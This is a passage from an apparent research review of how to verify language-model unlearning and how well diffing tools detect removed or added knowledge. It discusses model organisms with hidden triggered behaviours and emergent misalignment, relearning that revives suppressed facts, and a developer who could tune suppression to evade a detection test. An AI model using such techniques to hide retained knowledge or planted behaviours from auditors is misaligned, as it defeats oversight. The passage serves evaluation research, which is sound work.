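If the never-taught model's activations cause a loss of 2 nats and the unlearned model's cause a loss of 0.5, the layer counts as 25% erased. The final score is an average over layers, weighted by Δ₁. Jang and colleagues moved features from the original model into the unlearned one, which could supply knowledge the unlearned model lacked. Copying from the unlearned model into the original avoids that problem.

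Lee and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer "I don't know" on a fact whose answer was "historical fiction". The fact was 80% erased according to the logit lens, but only 21% erased according to the copying method. The lens always decodes activations with the same output layer, so it can miss an answer if unlearning rotates the activations. The later layers of the original model can sometimes still use the rotated activations. Kaleem's suppressed models can't reveal this weakness in the middle layers, because freezing keeps the encoding there unchanged.

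Lee and colleagues had already tried several such internal instruments on 30 models trained with the forgotten data and 30 trained without it, so Kaleem's claim that nobody had checked them against known cases is too strong. The logit lens separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.927, and Lee and colleagues' own method reached 0.971. But neither group included models with deliberately suppressed facts.

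### Probes and relearning disagree about real methods

Having tested the instruments on known cases, Kaleem applied them to the models unlearned with NPO and RMU:

| Model | Linear probes | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after NPO | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61 and 0.69 |
| Qwen3 after NPO | 0.54–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Qwen3 after RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.82 |

Probe results for these models are close to those for a model that was never taught the facts. Kaleem concludes from the relearning results that the knowledge is still there, and that both methods remove what a linear probe can read but not what makes relearning fast. Relearning may be fast because the weights remain close to those that encoded the facts.

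The evidence for this conclusion is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people on each side, chance alone can give an AUROC a standard error of up to about 0.06, so values of 0.58–0.61 are within two standard errors of 0.5. On Qwen3, they are also no higher than the NPO models' probe scores at the last block, which were 0.57–0.62. The disagreement looks larger on a second scale, on which the never-taught model is at 0 and the present model at 1:

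(score − never-taught score) / (present score − never-taught score)

Here the NPO models score 0.01–0.11 with the probe at block 21 and 0.70–0.84 with relearning. But the present model already answers nearly all the questions correctly, so it has little accuracy left to gain and the denominator for relearning may be very small. The RMU model scores 3.2 on this scale, which would put it far beyond a model that had nothing removed. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable where the present and never-taught models barely differ.

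On Qwen3, Kaleem let RMU change only parts of blocks 18, 19 and 20, so the activations entering block 18 are identical to the present model's, as they would be in a suppressed model with k = 18. The logit lens showed a partial trace of the cities in the middle layers, with an AUROC of 0.76. Together with the fast relearning, this is good evidence that the RMU model still has the facts and that the probes failed to detect them.

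Both halves of the relearning test use the same sentence patterns, which may affect how fast a model recovers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text with sentence structure similar to that of the forgotten material restored nearly all of that material within about 24 steps. In Kaleem's test, a model can't learn from sentence patterns alone which of the 12 cities belongs to a person it has not been retrained on. But the shared patterns could make the suppression easier to lift, so the amount of improvement may reflect how the facts were blocked more than how many survived.

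### When a forgotten answer becomes too unlikely

A model that was never taught about a person should not assign that person's true birth city an especially low probability. Unlearning often makes the true city far less likely than it is in the never-taught model, an effect Kaleem calls over-suppression. In GPT-2, the correct city's average log-probability is −9.0 nats in the never-taught model, compared with −46 and −28 in the two suppressed models and −33 and −36 in the two NPO models.

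The comparison needs a never-taught model because uniform guessing would be the wrong baseline. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 12 cities would give the correct one a log-probability of −2.5 nats. The never-taught model's value is well below that, probably because fine-tuning has trained it to name a city confidently even when it has no information about the person. Measured against uniform guessing, the never-taught model would itself look over-suppressed.

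NPO's objective helps explain why unlearning goes so far, because it has no term that stops training at the never-taught level. Its updates are scaled by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. When β is small, this factor shrinks slowly as r falls, and Kaleem set β to 0.1. The present model's original probability is close to 1, so when the answer in GPT-2 has fallen to the never-taught level of −9 nats, r is about e⁻⁹ and the factor is still 0.58. At −33 nats it is 0.07.

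Some of the drop comes from general damage to the model. To estimate how much, Kaleem measured the same change for the control people, whom no model had learned about. The table separates the two parts, and its last column gives the drop for control people as a fraction of the total drop for forgotten people.

| Model | Drop for control people (nats) | Further drop for forgotten people (nats) | Share from general damage |
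|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, k = 11 | 14.1 | 22.7 | 38% |
| GPT-2, suppressed, k = 9 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 54% |
| GPT-2 after NPO (two runs) | 15.9 and 16.8 | 7.8 and 9.7 | 67% and 63% |
| Qwen3, suppressed (three runs) | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 | 23–35% |
| Qwen3 after NPO (three runs) | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 30–43% |
| Qwen3 after RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 15% |

In GPT-2, about two thirds of the drop after NPO is therefore not specific to the forgotten people. The further drop was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model. Comparing the unlearned models with the never-taught model gave an AUROC of 0.10–0.17 for the answer's log-probability, so the forgotten answers usually had a lower probability in the unlearned models. On Qwen3, this AUROC was less stable between never-taught models, ranging from 0.37 to 0.63, but it stayed well above 0.17.

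In a parallel finding, Yang and Yeung report that gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference model's. Dorna and colleagues likewise describe gradient difference as forgetting too aggressively compared with a retrained model. Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung's result on held-out phrasings as the same phenomenon, but that result shows the opposite, because the correct answers were still too likely.

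The log-probability test requires only output probabilities and a matched never-taught model, and it flagged every unlearned model in the study. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found other traces of unlearning in outputs. On prompts related to the forgotten material, NPO models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, while RMU models spread it more widely. Such traces show that someone has altered the model, but not whether the fact survived. A method that erased a fact could also push the answer's probability below the never-taught level. Conversely, a developer who knew about the test could stop the suppression at that level, as happened by chance in some of Yang and Yeung's models with intact knowledge.

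Over-suppression is also a failure of unlearning. By Yoon and colleagues' standard, an unlearned model should keep any ability the reference model has. If a never-taught model would sometimes guess a person's birth city correctly, an unlearned model that almost never does so has not returned to the never-taught state.

### Measuring how far activations move

In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, Kaleem used a rule called the drift ratio. It counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if unlearning moved the activations for forgotten people at least 1.5 times as far as those for control people:

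drift ratio = relative movement on forgotten people / relative movement on control people

The rule made errors in both directions on cases with known answers. Kaleem used a LEACE edit to remove all linear information about the city from the present model's activations. In GPT-2, the edit had a ratio of only 1.08–1.40 and failed the rule at every layer. In Qwen3, it passed only from block 21 upwards. But Qwen3's suppressed model with k = 27 passed with a ratio of 1.60 at the last block, even though the 27 blocks below were unchanged. RMU also passed, with ratios of 2.9–3.4.

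The distance an edit moves an activation is a poor guide to whether it removed the city. Suppose an activation vector has length 100, and the part that identifies the city has length 5. Deleting that part moves the vector by 5. Adding a random vector of length 20 moves it four times as far and may leave the city readable. The ratio is also a poor guide for LEACE, which applies the same edit to all activations. The model guesses cities even for people it doesn't know, so deleting the city directions probably moves the control activations nearly as much as the others.

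After the LEACE edit, probe accuracy was 0, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The edit makes the average activation over all the forgotten people the same for every city. Leaving some of these people out to test the probe shifts the averages for the rest slightly away from those left out, so the probe learns the wrong pattern. The accuracy of 0 is therefore probably a side effect of the erasure and the way the people were divided, not a sign of unusually complete forgetting.

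Lee and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other measures of change. CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of texts in their activations, distinguished their models that had the knowledge from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.648. A measure based on Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's weights are to certain data, reached 0.712. Diffing tools that rank features by how much they change could have the same problem.

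### How far these results carry over

*Compared to What?* is a single-author preprint covering two small models and 48 forgotten people per model. Every fact is a one-word answer that the models learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning may affect such facts differently from those learned in pretraining. The suppressed models also hide facts in only one way, which leaves the lower part of the network unchanged. A detector that catches this kind of hiding could still miss facts that a method has scattered or rotated throughout the network.

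Kaleem also reports two programming errors that affected the earlier version. One shifted the positions of words in GPT-2's input when prompts of different lengths were processed together, which lowered the probability of the right answer for one fact from 99.9% to 2%. After the correction, the present model's accuracy on forgotten people rose from 38% to 100%. Such an error can make a fact look missing from a model that has it, so researchers should confirm that the present model passes every test before they label anything as missing from another model.

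### Using the models to test a diffing tool

The same models could be used to test crosscoders and other diffing tools. The following is a deduction from how Kaleem built the models, not a reported result.

Suppose a crosscoder compares the present model with a suppressed one at a layer below block k. Both models have the same activations x for every text, and the total reconstruction error can be rewritten as

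‖x − x̂^A‖² + ‖x − x̂^B‖² = 2·‖x − (x̂^A + x̂^B)/2‖² + ½·‖x̂^A − x̂^B‖²

The last term adds to the error whenever the two reconstructions differ, so an ideal crosscoder would give each active feature the same decoder vector in both models and a relative norm R of 0.5. Any loss of knowledge that a tool reports at this layer is a false positive. The DFC of Jiralerspong and Bricken would list exclusive features here regardless, so checking whether its reserved features respond specifically to the forgotten people would be more informative.

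This test is easy because it amounts to comparing a model with itself. A harder test would compare the present model with a second one that Kaleem trained with a different random seed. Both know all 108 people, but their activations differ by chance, as they would in most practical uses of a diffing tool.

The never-taught model truly lacks 48 facts that the present model has, and the two models share another 60, so a researcher could use them to measure both a tool's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. If the tool flagged 40 of the 48 missing facts and 6 of the 60 shared ones, its sensitivity would be 0.83 and its false-positive rate 0.10.

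However, a standard crosscoder might miss all 48 losses because it is designed to find missing features. The never-taught model still has a feature for Paris and lacks only the connection between Paris and certain people. The Paris feature could therefore have an R near 0.5 even though the model lacks those facts. A researcher could instead compare, person by person, how strongly each model's activations represent the correct city. A researcher could also teach the forgotten people a kind of fact that nobody else has, such as membership of an invented guild, so that the never-taught model might lack a whole feature.

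The most useful comparison for unlearning is above the frozen part, where a suppressed model's activations differ from the present model's but a probe can still read many of the cities. The share of those readable facts that a tool flags as missing estimates f, the rate at which it flags suppressed facts. The comparison with the never-taught model at the same layer gives s, its true sensitivity. If the tool then flags a share m of the forgotten facts in a model treated with NPO, the formula for wrong labels can be turned round to estimate the share p that is really erased:

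p = (m − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.8, f = 0.2 and m = 0.5, half the facts would be erased. This estimate is valid only if the tool responds to each fact in the NPO model as it does to either an erased or a suppressed fact in the reference models. That may not hold, because NPO on Qwen3 lowered the correct city's log-probability in the middle layers below the never-taught level, with a logit lens AUROC of 0.32–0.42. The suppressed models, in contrast, keep the city intact in those layers.

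## Diffing tools on unlearned and fine-tuned language models

No published study appears to have run a crosscoder or similar tool on a language model with a verified erasure and reported how many of the erased items the tool found. Researchers have tested diffing tools on models whose unlearning they checked only by asking questions, and on models that learned a new fact or habit through fine-tuning. These tests are relevant to detecting missing knowledge, but none directly measures a tool's sensitivity to it.

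The closest work concerns image generators. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents TRACER, a method that identifies the concepts a provider has removed from such a model and estimates how many there are, without knowing the targets or the unlearning algorithm. The paper describes concept unlearning as an attempt to suppress designated concepts, so TRACER is correct when it identifies a concept the provider targeted, even if the concept survives inside the model. Seo and Kim and Jang and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on models with removed knowledge, but they started from examples of the target and didn't ask whether a tool could find it without them.

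### Predicting the side effects of unlearning

Unlearning one subject can make a model worse at others. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, built a tool, MNEME, that predicts which ones by comparing the model before and after the change. It doesn't need the data that caused the change, and it works in four steps:

1. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of roughly 100,000 features from both models' activations at layer 14, on about 200 million tokens of general text.
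2. The tool assigns each feature to the original model, the changed model or both. For unlearned models it compares decoder norms, and for most other changes it uses latent scaling.
3. Llama 3.1 70B describes each feature from the texts on which it is most active. One description reads, in part, "terms related to chemistry".
4. A language model shortens each description to a category and matches it to the closest subject in MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

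To test the tool, the researchers applied RMU to three models until their accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, fell to about 30%. They then measured which MMLU subjects had become worse. If D is the set of degraded subjects and P the set that MNEME predicted, their accuracy measure is

accuracy = |D ∩ P| / |D|

This is the sensitivity to drops in subject scores. It doesn't measure how many of the removed concepts MNEME found, because the researchers didn't ask it to identify the hazardous knowledge that RMU targeted.

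They also tested MNEME on three fine-tuned models that had become more harmful. One had learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another had trained on ten examples of total obedience, and the third on ordinary instructions, which can also weaken a model's refusals. For these models, the score measures how well the features that grew stronger matched the harmful behavior. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o guess the effects from the type of training alone and also chose categories at random.

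| Change to the model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Zephyr 7B | 98% in the text, 88% in the chart | 41% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

Kassem and colleagues give different figures in their introduction: up to 95% for unlearning, 85% for benign fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment. For the insecure-code model, they report 92.2% accuracy on lost academic subjects but a recall of only 63.0%, although the two should be equal by their definition.

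A larger problem is that false alarms don't lower the score. A program that listed every MMLU subject would get 100%. Random choice scores 47% because it lists about 47% of the subjects, and it would have matched MNEME's 96% if it had listed 96% of them. The paper doesn't report how many unaffected subjects MNEME listed, which we would need to know to interpret its result on unlearning.

A tool that uses a dictionary of 100,000 features is likely to produce long lists. Suppose 200 features match a given subject, the tool wrongly flags 1% of all features, and one flagged feature is enough to list the subject. The tool then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of listing an unaffected subject. A stricter rule would reduce this, but a low error rate for individual features can still cause the tool to list many subjects wrongly.

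For the obedience and ordinary-instruction models, the paper reports perfect or nearly perfect precision, meaning that almost everything the tool flagged was correct. But random choice did about as well. In the obedience test, random choice had a recall of 48.7% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 65.3%, which implies a precision of about 99%. Random choice can be that precise only if nearly every possible choice is correct, so the tool had almost no opportunity to raise a false alarm.

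The list of degraded subjects may also contain errors. Llama 3 8B had some unmistakable losses, with accuracy falling from 74.6% to 25.7% on professional medicine and from 51.8% to 28.3% on virology. Zephyr lost 27 points on virology and 21 on computer security, but in each of four of its ten most affected subjects, including jurisprudence and college physics, it answered only about three fewer questions correctly. Differences that small can easily be due to chance. If the researchers counted those subjects as degraded, MNEME may have been credited with predicting losses that were only random variation.

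As the researchers increased the amount of forgetting from 10% to 50%, the distribution of decoder norms shifted steadily. They interpret this as a sign that features of the original model were being suppressed or removed. The crosscoder therefore seems to respond to the strength of unlearning, but the shift doesn't show which of the two happened.

### Losses outside the forget set

Strong evidence supports MNEME's premise that unlearning damages knowledge nobody meant to remove. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forget set. They looked for such questions in two ways.

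For the first set, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forgotten text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the second set, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions on any subject, with the highest reward for a valid question that made the unlearned model produce gibberish. They then filtered both sets to remove invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set.

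They tested RMU on Zephyr 7B and three other methods on Mistral 7B. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain data and training on mismatched answers. NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on retain data. In the table, an answer counts as failed if a language model gave it the lowest score, 1 out of 10.

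| Method | Failed answers near the forget set | Failed answers found by search | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The original models failed none of the questions near the forget set and at most 1% of those found by search. The unlearned models' failure rates in the search column are high because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already made the unlearned model fail. These rates prove that such holes exist but don't measure how common they are. The questions near the forget set are better evidence of frequency because the researchers wrote them without using the unlearned model. There were only 105 of these questions for RMU and 161 for the other methods, but failure rates of 32–75% are far too high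 to be due to chance.

As with overly broad filtering, a test may count correct reports of such losses as false positives. In an invented example, a researcher unlearns some facts and labels 100 neighbouring facts as present, but the model has lost 30 of them. The tool flags 24 of the 30 lost facts and 7 of the 70 that remain. The researcher counts 31 false positives out of 100, although the tool's real false-positive rate is 7/70, or 10%. Before labelling a neighbouring fact as present, a researcher should question the unlearned model about it. A standard benchmark can't replace this check, since the MMLU scores in the table barely change.

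Some of these losses may also appear in a model that was never trained on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes forget sets with high cross-influence, meaning that training on them also improved the model's predictions on other examples. If a few texts about one virus taught a model much of its general virology, a model retrained without them would be worse at virology in general. A diffing tool that reported this wider loss would be correct, even though the forget set covered only one virus.

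Other holes may be suppressed knowledge or a damaged ability to write answers. After RMU, for example, the model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by fine-tuning it on the harmless questions it had failed. One version of this training restored good answers to questions near the forget set, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to forget-set prompts from 0 to 90%. Since the repair questions excluded the forgotten material, LLMU had probably suppressed much of what it was supposed to remove.

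The repaired models also had new gaps in their knowledge. In a more careful attempt, the researchers ran three rounds of adding failed questions to the retain set, repeating the unlearning and searching again. After each round, the model still failed between 87% and 95% of the questions found by the new search. A list of unintended losses is therefore valid only for the unlearned model it was compiled from.

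### Finding what fine-tuning added

Researchers have better ground truth for models to which they added something, because they know what they taught. Such models, called model organisms, include one trained on false facts about baking and one trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested a new crosscoder on ten model organisms.

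An ordinary crosscoder can overlook a small change at little cost. If an activation vector has length 100 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, a crosscoder that ignores the difference leaves a squared error of at most 1, compared with a total squared length of about 20,000 for the two models. The new version adds a second loss that contains only the difference:

‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)·z‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, D_base and D_ft are the decoder matrices, and z holds the strengths of the features not reserved as shared. Ignoring the difference between a and b now leaves all of it unexplained. The researchers also collect both models' answers to the same prompts and run each answer through both models, so the training text includes whatever the fine-tuned model now does differently.

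For each organism, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They tested the effects of adding each feature to the model's activations and of subtracting it, and examined the texts on which it was most active. They counted an organism as solved if a feature controlled the planted behavior and responded to relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten, and a crosscoder with designated shared features solved six. The paper reports that two versions of the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder solved four each, but it lists five successes for one of them.

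The ten-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample. A tool that works on 74% of such models would solve all of ten independent cases about one time in twenty, and these ten aren't independent. Six of them come from three sets of harmful advice, each used to train a Llama and a Qwen model. The crosscoder's training text also included each organism's fine-tuning data when available. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference, which matters because someone looking for an unknown gap wouldn't have it.

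The paper calls an unsolved organism a "false positive", so its claim of a 0% false-positive rate for Delta-Crosscoder means only that the tool missed none of the ten. The researchers tested for false reports separately by running the tool on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the relative norms of the non-shared features all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful because a tool designed to amplify small differences might report some that don't exist. However, identical copies are the easiest possible case, and the comparison suggested earlier, between two models trained with different random seeds, would be harder.

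Some diffing tools use only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such tools on 1,000 real chat prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and the tool then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other tool passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers.

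They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts to which a hypothesis applies, and accuracy is the share of those for which it identifies the right model. Both tools found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often than the original. One such hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 prompts). Overall, the two tools were about equally accurate, which suggests that a compute-intensive autoencoder adds little when the evidence is limited to answers.

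Neither tool found the planted change in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated this assumption on these prompts. They acknowledge that their measures evaluate only the hypotheses a tool produces and can't show what the tool missed.

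A missing fact would be even harder to detect from a model's answers, because it affects them only when a prompt requires that fact. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the removed subject, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. If the set contained only one, the tools would still have very little to group into a pattern.

### Can an addition stand in for a removal?

A crosscoder treats its two models symmetrically. Swapping them leaves the reconstruction error unchanged and turns a relative norm of R into 1 − R. The extra loss in Delta-Crosscoder also stays the same, because the swap reverses the sign of both differences and squaring removes the sign. If the tool finds a feature that fine-tuning added, it would find the same feature missing from the base model after the swap.

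Some planted additions therefore count as verified gaps in the base model. In one organism, the researchers had implanted the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model had no such training and correctly rejected the claim, so it can serve as a reference model that was never taught the false fact. Delta-Crosscoder solved both false-fact organisms, the crosscoder with designated shared features solved one, and the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders solved neither. If the base model is treated as the one with missing knowledge, these results are the closest available to a detection rate for verified absences in language models, although they cover only two cases.

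Even in these cases, the tools found the topic but not the missing fact. The feature for the baking organism responds to words such as cake, butter, eggs, temperature and 450. Someone who saw it listed as missing from the base model might wrongly conclude that the model knows nothing about baking. Steering provides evidence against that conclusion. Adding the feature to the base model's activations made that model endorse the false claim, so its later layers could evidently use the direction.

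The six organisms trained on harmful advice are even less suitable as examples of absence. Adding the main feature to the base model made it give harmful advice too. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already had this capability, though it was normally inactive, and that fine-tuning made it easier to trigger. Swapping the base and fine-tuned models would therefore test whether the tool detects suppression.

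Unlearning also differs from fine-tuning in reverse. Suppose knowledge of a subject contributes a vector k to the original model's activations, and unlearning removes a share γ of it and adds a disturbance e. The change in the activations is

e − γ·k

A planted addition read backwards has γ = 1 and e = 0, so the two models differ only in the missing knowledge. With RMU, γ may be small and e large. For example, if k has length 3, γ is 0.2 and e has length 20, the removed part has length 0.6 and the disturbance is more than thirty times as long. A tool that ranks features by the size of the difference would list the disturbance first and might miss the removed part entirely.

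A feature for lost knowledge is also easy to confuse with a feature for RMU's disturbance, because the disturbance appears mainly on forget text. If that text is about biology, the disturbance feature will be most active on biology text, and an automatic description will probably label it "biology". A feature for lost biology knowledge would get the same label. The relative norm distinguishes them, since the lost-knowledge feature belongs to the original model and the disturbance feature to the unlearned one. When a tool is scored on unlearned models, only features specific to the original model should therefore count as reports of missing knowledge. Delta-Crosscoder's main evaluation examined features at the opposite end of the relative-norm ranking.

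A method that works on one type of change can also fail on another. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. For each of several models, they made 4,760 variants, each with a hidden interest in one topic that appears only after a secret code. They trained the add-on on 4,660 variants and tested it on the other 100. For Qwen3 4B, its descriptions of the topic scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. They trained a second add-on to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22.

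When the researchers swapped the two add-ons, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, close to the minimum of 1. Another add-on, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that more varied training might help. But their add-ons had learned from thousands of labelled examples and still failed on a different kind of addition, so there is little reason to assume that a tool trained this way would recognise removals. A crosscoder doesn't learn from labelled changes, and its symmetry gives more reason to expect it to work on removals, at least when a removal adds no new mechanisms to the model.

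### Are planted changes too easy to find?

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave such strong traces that almost any tool would find them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues later used. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

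To translate this average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Depending on the model and type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text much like its fine-tuning data.

To measure how much this revealed, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. When it could ask the models up to five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with this simple averaging method and found similar scores on false facts, harmful advice and the word game, while averaging did better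 on a hidden preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score on these organisms may therefore be due in large part to how easy they are.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, so the tendency had helped there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the tendency had been raising it. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. Overfitting is therefore a good explanation for the Qwen and Llama models but a less certain one for Gemma.

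Training on a wider domain left weaker traces, and ordinary chat-tuning, which uses many kinds of conversation, left few or no detectable ones. A tool's success on narrowly trained model organisms is therefore weak evidence that it would detect changes from the varied training that developers give their products.

The main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers added different amounts of ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale, where 2 means it identified the topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so detection may have dropped partly because there was less change to detect. Training on fewer documents involved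 the same trade-off, and suppressing the concept during fine-tuning helped little. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should.

The same objection probably applies to unlearned models, though nobody seems to have measured these traces in them. For three of their methods, Ko and colleagues used a forget set of only 50 harmful texts, which is at least as narrow as the data for a typical model organism. Training on retain data may weaken the traces, as mixing in other data does in fine-tuning. If strong traces remain, a tool could identify the removed subject by detecting the editing, even if the model still had the knowledge. The unusually low probability of forgotten answers, described earlier, is another such trace.

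A researcher could distinguish detection of missing knowledge from detection of editing by applying an unlearning method to invented facts that the model never learned. This would edit the model without creating a gap, so a tool that reported those facts as missing from the edited copy but not the original would be responding to the editing. The opposite control is a model trained on filtered data, which has a gap but no traces of later editing. A tool that finds the gap in the filtered model and reports none in the edited one would have much better support than any tool has now.

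All of these tests concern individual facts, single habits or academic subjects. They don't test whether a tool would detect that a model lacks a broad concept, such as fairness, or a value, such as concern for people's privacy. A broad concept affects answers on many subjects, so a tool might have more chances to detect its absence. But its effects may also be as diffuse as those of chat-tuning, which the averaging method barely detected. None of the models in these experiments verifiably lacks a value, so the experiments can't show how well a tool would detect a missing one.
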